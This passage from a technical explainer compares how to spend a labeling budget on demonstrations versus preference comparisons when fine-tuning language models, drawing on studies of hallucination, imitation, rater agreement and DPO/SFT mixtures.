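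A model trained on demonstrations can still be right more often than its writers, without extra labels, if developers sample from it at a reduced temperature, as they usually do. This setting makes likely outputs even likelier. Suppose the writers give the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over four different wrong answers. A perfect imitator, sampled normally, is right 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it's right 64% of the time, and at 0.25 it's right 93% of the time. Low temperature works like a vote among the writers, favoring their most common answer. If the 60% had all made the same mistake, it would favor that mistake instead, and at 0.25 the model would be wrong 84% of the time.

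Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated below a set limit, then measured the models' strength against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, because voting removes errors only if different players make different ones. They also found that most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where a weak player's occasional blunder would otherwise decide the game.

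It's unclear how much of this carries over to hired writers. The full chess dataset held about a billion games, while a labeling budget buys thousands of answers, usually one per prompt. Some chess moves are also simply better than others, whereas there are many ways to write a letter of condolence, and the most common phrasing is unlikely to be the best. If forty writers share a bad habit, none of their answers will counteract it. A developer can at least avoid adding to the problem with instructions that encourage such habits.

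The proof also concerns a model that learns only from its demonstrations. A language model has knowledge from pretraining that no single writer has, so a few examples in a good style may lead it to give answers that their writers couldn't have produced. WebGPT's answers did beat its demonstrators' answers, but it also used comparisons.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Better writers are more likely to include information that is new to the model. Training on their answers can do harm because the model may learn to guess when it has no basis for an answer, producing the confident falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations.

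In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this idea with Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They first asked the model a set of short factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question. From each prompt they took the most likely answer and 16 random samples, and they counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then trained on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts and tested the models on other questions.

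The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the models had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and those facts barely lowered accuracy. When training ran for 50 passes, they lowered it a great deal. The test accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and its accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

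A simple regression described most of the variation:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where each $N$ counts the training examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. A dataset that is half known and half unknown, once the model has learned all of it, therefore leaves accuracy about half a point below the starting value of 36.9. The second half of the money has canceled the first.

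Later studies agree on the main effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts left out of the training data peaked at 93% once the model had picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed level, so the extra training alone didn't cause the drop. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that learning new facts quickly damages a model's knowledge of old ones, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevents this. A possible mechanism, from earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more likely after training, even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

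A developer can reduce this risk cheaply by asking the base model a question before paying someone to answer it. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing examples the model didn't know prevented most of the damage. Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts it always got right (40.5%), so the easiest questions aren't necessarily the best. Checking what the model knows is harder for long answers, where one page can contain dozens of claims and only some of them are new to the model.

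If the model needs new facts, putting them in the prompt may work better than training on them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3's training data ended and asked questions that required combining each event with another fact. A model already trained to reason through such questions got 55% right after further training on the events and 71% when it had the relevant event in its prompt.

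### Style without substance

Gekhman's models eventually learned the facts in their demonstrations, but often a model learns only how the answers look. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

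However, on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, the imitation model scored 15, below both its 13-billion-parameter base model (20) and ChatGPT (31). It did copy ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model also used one 81% of the time, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself, compared with 13% for the base model. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong.

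This is roughly what one would expect from the loss. A confident opening or a bulleted list appears in a large share of the demonstrations, so training reinforces it thousands of times, while any particular fact may appear once. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites measurements showing that SFT mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

The demonstrations in this experiment came from a stronger model, but a weak base model that imitates a human specialist could fail in the same way. The remedy is to narrow the task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose to 27, closing more than half of the gap. A limited demonstration budget is therefore better spent on one well-defined task than on improving the model at everything, and the developer has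 to check the result with something other than raters' impressions.

### Errors in long answers

A demonstration shows the model what to write after a correct beginning. When the model writes by itself, each token depends on the ones it has already written, including its mistakes, and the demonstrations may not show it how to recover. If a model makes a serious error at one token in a thousand, and errors are independent, 39% of its 500-token answers and 86% of its 2,000-token answers will contain at least one.

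The classic analysis is even more pessimistic. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the model departs from the writer at each of $H$ steps. It has $H$ chances to depart, and if it can't recover, each departure may lose up to $H$ steps' worth of quality, so the expected loss can grow as $\varepsilon H^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid this quadratic growth. If this result applied to language, a developer who wanted answers ten times as long might need a hundred times as many demonstrations to keep the total loss the same.

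Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic result depends on assuming that the learner may need a separate rule for every step. A language model uses the same weights at every token, so what it learns at one position helps at the others. They prove that when such a model is trained with the usual SFT loss to imitate a writer who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the loss in quality grows at most linearly with length. If each answer is scored as a whole on a fixed scale, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with length. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this, and their simplified language tests mostly did too.

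The proof assumes that the model can represent the writer's behavior exactly. That seems doubtful when the writer has looked something up or worked out a result on paper and the demonstration contains only the conclusion. The model can't reproduce the missing steps, and a long answer gives it more places to guess. Demonstrations that include the intermediate work avoid some of this, but they take longer to write.

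Developers can also pay people to correct the model's own answers at the point where they go wrong, so that the data include examples of recovering from mistakes. Robotics researchers have done this successfully. But Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model or the task, this approach has no general advantage over ordinary demonstrations. It may still help with a particular model, which a developer could test with a small batch of corrections before paying for many.

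## What comparisons teach and when they are worth their price

The one bit mentioned earlier is the most that a comparison can carry. It usually carries much less, because raters make mistakes. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use a standard formula for the information to expect from one choice:

$$I = H(\text{choice}) - H(\text{choice} \mid \text{what the rater values}).$$

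$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about what the rater will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew exactly what the rater values, and it comes from slips and close calls. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one and that the rater picks the better one 75% of the time. The first term is 1 bit and the second is

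$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81,$$

so the comparison carries about 0.19 bits. If the developer was already 90% sure which answer was better, the same choice would carry only 0.07.

At 0.19 bits each, it would take about 1,600 comparisons to match the 300-bit demonstration imagined earlier, but in the book task a demonstration cost only 3.6 times as much as a comparison. Demonstrations therefore provide far more bits for the money. Comparisons can still be worth buying because most of a demonstration's bits concern details of wording, whereas a comparison is entirely about which answer is better.

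### What makes up for the missing bits

In comparisons, raters judge answers that the policy wrote, including its mistakes. Suppose a policy invents a fact in 10% of its summaries. Demonstrations by careful writers contain no invented facts, so SFT makes summaries with invented facts less likely only in the way it makes all other undemonstrated answers less likely. If raters compare random pairs of the policy's summaries, about 180 of every 1,000 pairs will have exactly one summary with an invented fact, and each of those labels can teach the model to avoid inventing facts.

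By the same arithmetic, returns fall as a fault becomes rarer. Once the policy invents facts in only 1% of its summaries, 1,000 comparisons will include about 20 pairs with an invented fact. Comparisons are therefore a good way to remove common faults, but removing rare ones this way is expensive unless the developer can find the suspicious answers before paying anyone to read them.

The other advantage is that a reward model can keep grading new answers. It isn't obvious why this should help, since the grades are based only on the human judgments already collected.

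### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) take up this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can't add information to it. Fitting a reward model to comparisons can lose some of the information the raters gave, and sampling new answers from the policy adds none about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, training a policy against a reward model produces the same policy as training it directly on the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences.

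The experiments gave a different result. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained one group with DPO directly on the human comparisons. For the other group, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries for each post. Both groups started from the same SFT model and used the same settings and number of training steps. The models trained on pairs chosen by the reward model had win rates 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap was about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the human data.

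A developer who already has a set of comparisons can get more from it without buying more labels. But having a machine grade more answers eventually stops helping. When Swamy and colleagues added new prompts and nearly tripled the machine-graded data, the win rate barely changed.

Their explanation is that a good grader can be simpler than a good writer. In their example of a maze, a model learning to grade routes needs only enough examples to notice that the better routes reach the exit without passing through walls, while a model learning to solve the maze directly has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good grader but far too small to train a good writer. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the simple grader scores highly, which rules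 out many policies that would have fitted the comparisons equally well.

Some of the evidence for this is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that grading summaries doesn't require a large model. Separate reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than policies trained with DPO did.

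The researchers then tried to make the advantage disappear. In one test, they limited summaries to two words, so that writing one was hardly more complex than grading it. The extra round of machine-graded training gained only about 1 point. In the other, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in the human-written one. To predict that score, a reward model would need enough information about the human-written summary to generate it, so grading would be no easier than writing, and the extra round gave no improvement.

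These results fit the explanation well, but they come from one kind of task and mostly from one machine judge. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered, which included better control over how far the policy drifts and reward models' ability to learn from more varied data.

People who say that judging is easier than writing often mean that a person can choose between two answers faster than she can write one. That speed lowers the price of each comparison, whereas a simple grading rule lets a model learn more from each one. A task can have either property without the other. For example, someone with the human-written summary in front of her could work out a ROUGE-L score quickly, but a learned grader didn't help in that case. Short labeling times therefore don't by themselves show that comparisons will be worth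 the money.

### When raters can't tell

Comparisons aren't worth buying if raters can't recognize the better answer. A rater who is right 55% of the time provides about 0.007 bits per choice, so a developer would need 26 times as many comparisons to get the same information as from a rater who is right 75% of the time. Raters can also be wrong more often than right, for instance when a persuasive answer misleads them. A rater who picks the worse answer 75% of the time still provides 0.19 bits per choice, because a developer who knew this could reverse every label. If the developer doesn't know, they will train the policy toward worse answers, and buying more labels will only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

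*Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that human annotators may lack expertise in some kinds of math and coding problems. Even summaries can be hard to judge. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites earlier findings that crowdworkers' ratings of summaries didn't correlate with those of experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons that crowdworkers and screened experts each judged twice, and reports that the two groups differ widely on individual items, although a ranking of a few models can hide this. A reward model learns from the individual items, so similar rankings give a developer little reason to treat the two groups as interchangeable when hiring.

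A developer can estimate how often raters are right from how often they agree, as in the earlier calculation for WebGPT. Under the same assumptions, two raters who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

The table applies this formula to several sets of ratings. In one, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In another, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days.

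| Ratings | Agreement | Estimated share of correct labels | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, two summaries from the same trained policy (Stiennon and colleagues) | 65% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Researchers, a model's summary and a human's (same project) | 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| Hired labelers, all kinds of pair (same project) | 72% | 83% | 0.35 |
| Experts, research reports | 71% | 83% | 0.34 |
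| The same people three days later | 68% | 80% | 0.28 |

The first two rows matter most for a budget. Comparing two summaries from a policy that has already been through reinforcement learning yields less than half as much information as comparing an SFT model's summary with a human's. As the policy improves, a developer ends up buying pairs of the first kind, so each comparison is worth less even if its price and the raters' skill stay the same.

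The last row shows that people often disagree with their own earlier choices, so differences in taste don't explain all disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, that difference could easily be chance.

If experts disagree because they make mistakes, a model can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. By the formula, two experts who are each right 83% of the time agree with each other only 71% of the time, but a model that was always right would agree with either of them 83% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, which would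 then be too low. The paper's own model reached 66%, so it may have more room to improve with better training than the paper suggests.

Raters' mistakes seem to be fairly independent, at least for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% or so expected if mistakes were independent. The researchers still usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs.

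Better instructions may be a cheaper way to improve labels. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three annotators judged each example, and improved instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. Its experts earned 250 dollars an hour. At that wage, a ten-minute comparison costs about 42 dollars, so it makes sense to test the instructions on a small batch before buying thousands of labels. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement among their own researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of that increase may be due to persuasion, but it suggests that many disagreements come from details that one reader noticed and another missed.

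A developer can raise agreement by choosing easy pairs, so higher agreement isn't always better. In the summarization data, raters voted 22–0 on one pair, where the losing summary garbled a post by someone dating a married man and the winning one explained the situation clearly. They split 11–11 on another pair, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, choosing the pairs with the most agreement, the pairs with the least, a balanced range, or a random sample. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate.

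The best choice also depended on what the developer wanted to measure. The reward model trained on high-agreement pairs produced scores that had a rank correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the balanced set. For relevance (whether a summary includes the important content), the balanced set did better, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement pairs. A developer who mainly wants to prevent invented facts might pay for high-agreement pairs.

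Throwing out doubtful labels that a developer has already paid for seems to be a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful but still worth including, and that dropping the labelers with poorer agreement didn't help. Labels that conflict because people want different things may be an exception. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as formatting. The formula above doesn't apply to such pairs, because they have no single correct label.

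### Answers the policy never writes

The earlier example of a format that a base model uses once in 10,000 answers showed why comparisons are a poor way to teach what the policy rarely writes. A simple bound shows how severe this limit can be. A developer can use comparisons without any further training through best-of-n sampling, which means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The method can only return an answer that it has drawn, so

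$$P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y \mid x) \le n\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

The largest $n$ that Stiennon and colleagues tried was 512. An answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts would appear in fewer than one in 1,900 sets of 512 samples, so even a perfect reward model could rarely select it. Reinforcement learning can go further because it repeatedly samples from an improved policy, but it can't reward an answer until the policy has written it. Methods that train only on a fixed set of pairs depend even more on what the pairs contain. Swamy and colleagues describe a proof by Song and colleagues (2024) that DPO needs its data to cover more of the possible answers than reinforcement learning with fresh samples does.

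Developers can give raters a wider choice by including answers from other sources. In about 44% of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, one of the summaries was the human-written one. Those human-written summaries were free, but other developers would have to pay for both the writing and the judging. The comparison adds something new only if a person actually makes it. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version of skipping the judging and assuming the human's answer always wins, with a fresh sample from the policy as the loser, changes the model on average exactly as SFT does. Human judgments can also guide later spending, because if raters start to prefer the model's answers to the writers', further demonstrations from the same writers are unlikely to be worth much.

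### Demonstrations first

The coverage limit suggests buying some demonstrations before any comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues prove a version of this for robots that learn what their users want.

In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. The robot assumes that the user values a movement $\xi$ according to a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the goal and height above the table:

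$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi).$$

The robot has to learn the weights $\omega$. A demonstration gives it a rough estimate, which it then refines by asking the user to compare pairs of movements, choosing each pair to maximize the expected information. Starting with demonstrations provably yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons. A demonstration is equally informative at any time because the robot doesn't choose what the user will show it, but the robot can choose better pairs to compare after seeing a demonstration.

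In simulations, the robot learned the weights as well from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 in the arm task. The first demonstration therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 comparisons respectively, and was the better buy unless it cost more than that many comparisons. The human cost ratios worked out earlier are all well below 10, the smallest of these numbers.

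Demonstrations after the first helped much less. Using three instead of one clearly helped in the moon-landing game, helped only early on in the driving task, and slowed learning in the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give. Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, and they preferred the result of one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the result of five demonstrations. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard.

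The choice of pairs also mattered. An older method chose pairs where the robot was most uncertain about the user's answer, but people could hardly tell these pairs apart. A self-driving car might ask whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. The car can't predict the answer, but the owner would be guessing too, so both terms in the information formula are close to 1 bit and their difference is close to zero. Developers of language models can waste money in the same way by paying someone to choose between two nearly identical answers from a model.

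Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking questions. The robot should continue as long as the information from the best available question is worth more than the question costs, with both measured in the same units. A developer could apply the same rule to the next batch of comparisons, though converting bits of information into dollars would be difficult.

The order made only a small difference in their simulations, and their proof doesn't transfer directly to language models. The proof relies on choosing questions based on earlier answers, while developers often just sample pairs from the policy. It also relies on the reward being a weighted sum of a few known features, which isn't true for language models. But developers have another reason to start with demonstrations, because a model trained on them writes answers worth comparing. They would need experiments with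 language models to find out how many demonstrations to buy before switching to comparisons.

### When the price is right

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, give a formal condition for spending money on preferences, although in a rather different setting. They imagine a researcher with a large set of items and two free AI predictions for each. For one unit of money, the researcher can learn which prediction is closer to the truth. For $\rho$ units, where $\rho$ is greater than 1, she can learn the true value, which also settles which prediction is closer. With $n_{\text{lab}}$ true values and $n_{\text{pre}}$ preferences, the budget is

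$$\rho\, n_{\text{lab}} + n_{\text{pre}} \le B.$$

The goal is to estimate some quantity, such as how politeness varies with the use of phrases like "I think", as precisely as possible.

The researcher always needs some true values, however many preferences they buy. Suppose politeness runs from 1 to 25 and two AI models predict 10 and 14 for a request. If 14 is closer, the true score could be anything above 12. Dong and colleagues prove that, if true values contain any relevant information that preferences lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

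Whether she should also buy preferences depends on the price. Let $e_1$ measure how much an item contributes to the estimate when its true value is known, $e_2$ when only the preference and the predictions are known, and $e_3$ when only the predictions are. If the researcher picks items at random, the best plan includes some preferences whenever

$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}.$$

The right side is the information gained from a true value divided by the information gained from a preference. If a preference provides 30% of the gain from a true value, some preferences are worth buying once a true value costs more than 3.3 times as much as a preference. This is the same reasoning as in the budget equation for demonstrations and comparisons, with precision in place of model quality.

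However, a true value in this model is a measured outcome, such as a politeness score, while a demonstration is a written answer. Writing a good answer to a prompt doesn't show which of two other answers is better, so the proof that some true values are always necessary doesn't extend to demonstrations. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a true value is probably a reliable check of whether an answer is correct.

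The preferences are also unrealistically accurate. In the experiment on 5,512 online requests, Dong and colleagues computed them from the human politeness scores, which added no rater errors. Such errors would lower $e_2$ and raise the price ratio at which preferences become worthwhile. Buying a mix of preferences and true values did give more precise estimates than buying true values alone, but the experiment assumed that a true value costs 20 to 200 times as much as a preference, and the lowest ratio in the simulations was 5. These ratios are all higher than in the book task, where a demonstration cost 1.6 to 3.6 times as much as a comparison.

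## Experiments that hold the budget fixed

The direct way to find out whether to spend the next dollar on demonstrations or comparisons is to train the same model on several mixtures of the two that cost the same, and see which works best. Few researchers have done this, because testing several splits means buying more labels than any one split needs. Wu and colleagues came close in 2021 with their work on book summaries. In two later papers, researchers tested far more splits, but they built their mixtures from existing datasets and so didn't pay human prices for both kinds of label.

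### The same people writing and judging

The only demonstrations Stiennon and colleagues could test comparisons against were Reddit users' own summaries, which Wu and colleagues describe as often poor. The book project allowed a fairer test because the same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, under the same guidelines.

The test covered only the simplest part of the task, summarizing single passages from the beginning of a book. The team trained three versions of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. Labelers then compared summaries sampled from the versions trained on 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, making about as many comparisons for each version as it had demonstrations. The team fitted a reward model to each set of comparisons and ran one round of reinforcement learning. The hours in the table are based on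 the earlier timings of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 minutes per grouped comparison.

| Labels | Labeler hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 | – |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 730 | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 | – |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,470 | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

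After the first 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons improved the model about as much as 5,000 more demonstrations, but took 190 hours instead of 540. An hour of comparing therefore helped as much as almost three hours of writing, purely because comparing is faster. After 10,000 demonstrations, the returns to demonstrations had fallen far enough that each comparison improved the model more than another demonstration did, so comparisons would have been the better choice even if the two had cost the same.

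Demonstrations still took up most of the labeling hours in both mixtures. At these labeling speeds, an SFT share of 50% of the labels is 74% of the hours. The same 730 hours could have produced 2,500 demonstrations and about 12,000 comparisons, and nobody knows whether that would have worked better or much worse. The experiment shows that a developer with 5,000 or 10,000 demonstrations of this kind should start collecting comparisons, but it doesn't identify the best split.

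The result may understate the value of comparisons for larger models. On whole books, reinforcement learning beat imitation by more at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion, although the reinforcement learning models had used far more labels than the imitation baseline. Wu and colleagues also found that reward models worked less well on book passages than on Reddit posts.

More labels could also make a model worse. The last 175-billion-parameter model that the team trained on tasks from whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suspected poor input summaries and noisy comparisons, among other causes, but couldn't rule out a bug.

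### Five splits and four tasks

Raghavendra and colleagues built training sets of 100 to 20,000 examples, with SFT shares of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, counted in labels. They mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using SFT first and then DPO. Including smaller models, they completed more than 1,000 training runs. To make this feasible, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

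They trained and tested each skill separately, with data from these sources:

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' own summaries | Human choices from Stiennon and colleagues | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated answers in the HelpSteer datasets | Highest-rated against lowest-rated answers | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
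| Following instructions | Tülu 3 dataset | Tülu 3 dataset | Accuracy on IFEval, a test with explicit constraints |
| Grade-school math | GPT-4o solutions with correct final answers | Model solutions scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on the GSM8K test |

No prompt appeared in both stages. The researchers had tried reusing prompts in early experiments and found that performance suffered. Reusing prompts could lower labeling costs, since a labeler who has just read a passage to write a summary could compare two other summaries without reading it again. But the saving may not be worth it if the model learns less from the second label.

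Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As budgets grew, the best mixtures contained a larger proportion of comparisons. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced DPO with KTO, a related method that learns from answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. The paper gives 1,000 examples as the upper limit for SFT's advantage, but its conclusion recommends the mixture for budgets above 10,000, so it's less clear where the switch from SFT alone to a mixture happens.

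Even the best way to spend a small budget can leave a model worse than it was before. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human summarization data, using the preferred summaries for SFT and the full pairs for DPO. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 41%. The rate fell to 20% with 230 examples and took about 6,000 examples to recover, which would cost $7,800 at their assumed price. Wang and colleagues saw a similar dip in Qwen models trained on demonstrations alone for the same task, and suggest that the Reddit data may be very different from Qwen's pretraining data. Developers should therefore measure the model's performance before training it, because the first few thousand dollars of data may make it worse.

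In Raghavendra and colleagues' paper, training on 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share worked about as well as training on 20,000 with a 75% share on summarization, helpfulness and math. The smaller set has 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons. The larger one has 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, so it contains more of both. The additional 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 comparisons therefore brought little or no net benefit.

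Additional demonstrations may have stopped helping. In math, the GSM8K training set has only about 7,500 questions, so 15,000 demonstrations must include multiple solutions to some questions. Heavy SFT may also leave a model that later training can't improve as much. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that models overtrained during SFT on math problems had less potential to improve through reinforcement learning, and that their scores beforehand didn't reveal the problem. A developer who buys demonstrations to raise the score after SFT could therefore end up with a worse final model, so the split has to be judged after both stages.

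The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Training another model on the larger set with most of its demonstrations removed would have helped. If that model had done better, developers with a large stock of old demonstrations would have a reason to leave some of them out.

### The cold start

Even if large budgets favor comparisons, Raghavendra and colleagues found that skipping demonstrations altogether works badly. When they applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but improved only modestly at math.

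One of their test questions shows what goes wrong. Gloria can buy either a pair of boots or two pairs of heels that together cost 5 dollars less than the boots. One pair of heels costs 33 dollars and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost 104 dollars. Four versions of Llama answered as follows:

- The base model wrote only that the boots cost 200 dollars.
- After 1,000 demonstrations, the model worked through the problem in the required format, but subtracted the 5 dollars instead of adding them and got 94.
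- After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, it wrote numbered steps, made up a price of 38 dollars for the boots, and then repeated the same meaningless sum line after line.
- After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got 104 in the required format.

The researchers checked 50 answers by hand and found the same general pattern. Training with DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the exact format or bring much improvement. The DPO-only model's answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data and 446 for the model trained on both kinds of label.

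Their explanation is that DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its reference model. If the reference is a base model that usually answers in a few words, step-by-step solutions are very different from its usual output, so the penalty discourages them. When they tested this by weakening the penalty, math scores rose only slightly, so the penalty is probably only part of the explanation.

The choice of pairs may be another cause. The researchers sampled the math solutions from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so in most pairs both solutions were probably written in steps. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so making both answers ten times more likely doesn't change it. The model therefore can't learn much about the right format from pairs in which both answers use it, however many such pairs the developer buys.

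This also means that the mixture with no demonstrations in its budget still depended on 1,000 demonstrations that the budget didn't count. The experiment doesn't show what would happen for a developer with no demonstrations at all, who would have to pay people to compare the base model's own answers. In some of those pairs, only one answer would show its work, which might teach the format better, but labelers would also have to read a lot of very bad math.

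Fixing this problem took few demonstrations. With the total fixed at 10,000 labels, the researchers compared SFT shares of 10%, 1% and 0%. A small number of demonstrations made a large difference in math, and the researchers report improvements of 15 to 20% from giving SFT less than a tenth of the budget. Instruction following improved more gradually. However, if a demonstration costs three times as much as a preference comparison, the 1,000 demonstrations in a 10% share would take 25% of the dollars.

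The cold start doesn't affect every kind of training equally. Raghavendra and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers improved a base model's reasoning through reinforcement learning without SFT. That model learned from automatic rewards for its own answers, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. Their experiment is good evidence for buying some demonstrations before running DPO, but weaker evidence about other methods.

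Even with the best split, math performance improved only modestly over SFT alone. So the case for spending most of the budget on comparisons is stronger for summaries and helpfulness than for math, where developers can often check answers automatically anyway.

### Changing the prices

Counting the budget in labels treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive, so Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated the cost of each training set in their math and instruction-following experiments at different prices. This requires no new training because a model's score doesn't depend on what its data cost. Their GPT-4o math data cost 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. They also simulated ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 1:1 and 1:5. The ratios for human labels in the book task, 1.6 to 3.6, fall within this range.

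They conclude that at most prices it is better to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons. SFT alone was better when the budget was small or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

The same method can be used to calculate the labeling cost on each side of the match between 5,000 and 20,000 examples. In this table, the cheaper of the two labels always costs 1 unit.

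| Cost ratio | Cost of 5,000 examples, 25% SFT share in labels | Cost of 20,000 examples, 75% SFT share in labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 16,250 | 155,000 | 90% |
| 5:1 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 88% |
| 2:1 | 6,250 | 35,000 | 82% |
| 1:1 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 75% |
| 1:5 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |

The smaller set is cheaper at every price because it contains fewer labels of each kind. But the table compares a good plan with a wasteful one, so it doesn't show that prices hardly matter. In a choice between two sensible plans, such as buying 1,000 more demonstrations or 1,000 more comparisons, a price ratio of 10:1 instead of 1:1 could easily change the answer.

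### How precise does the split have to be?

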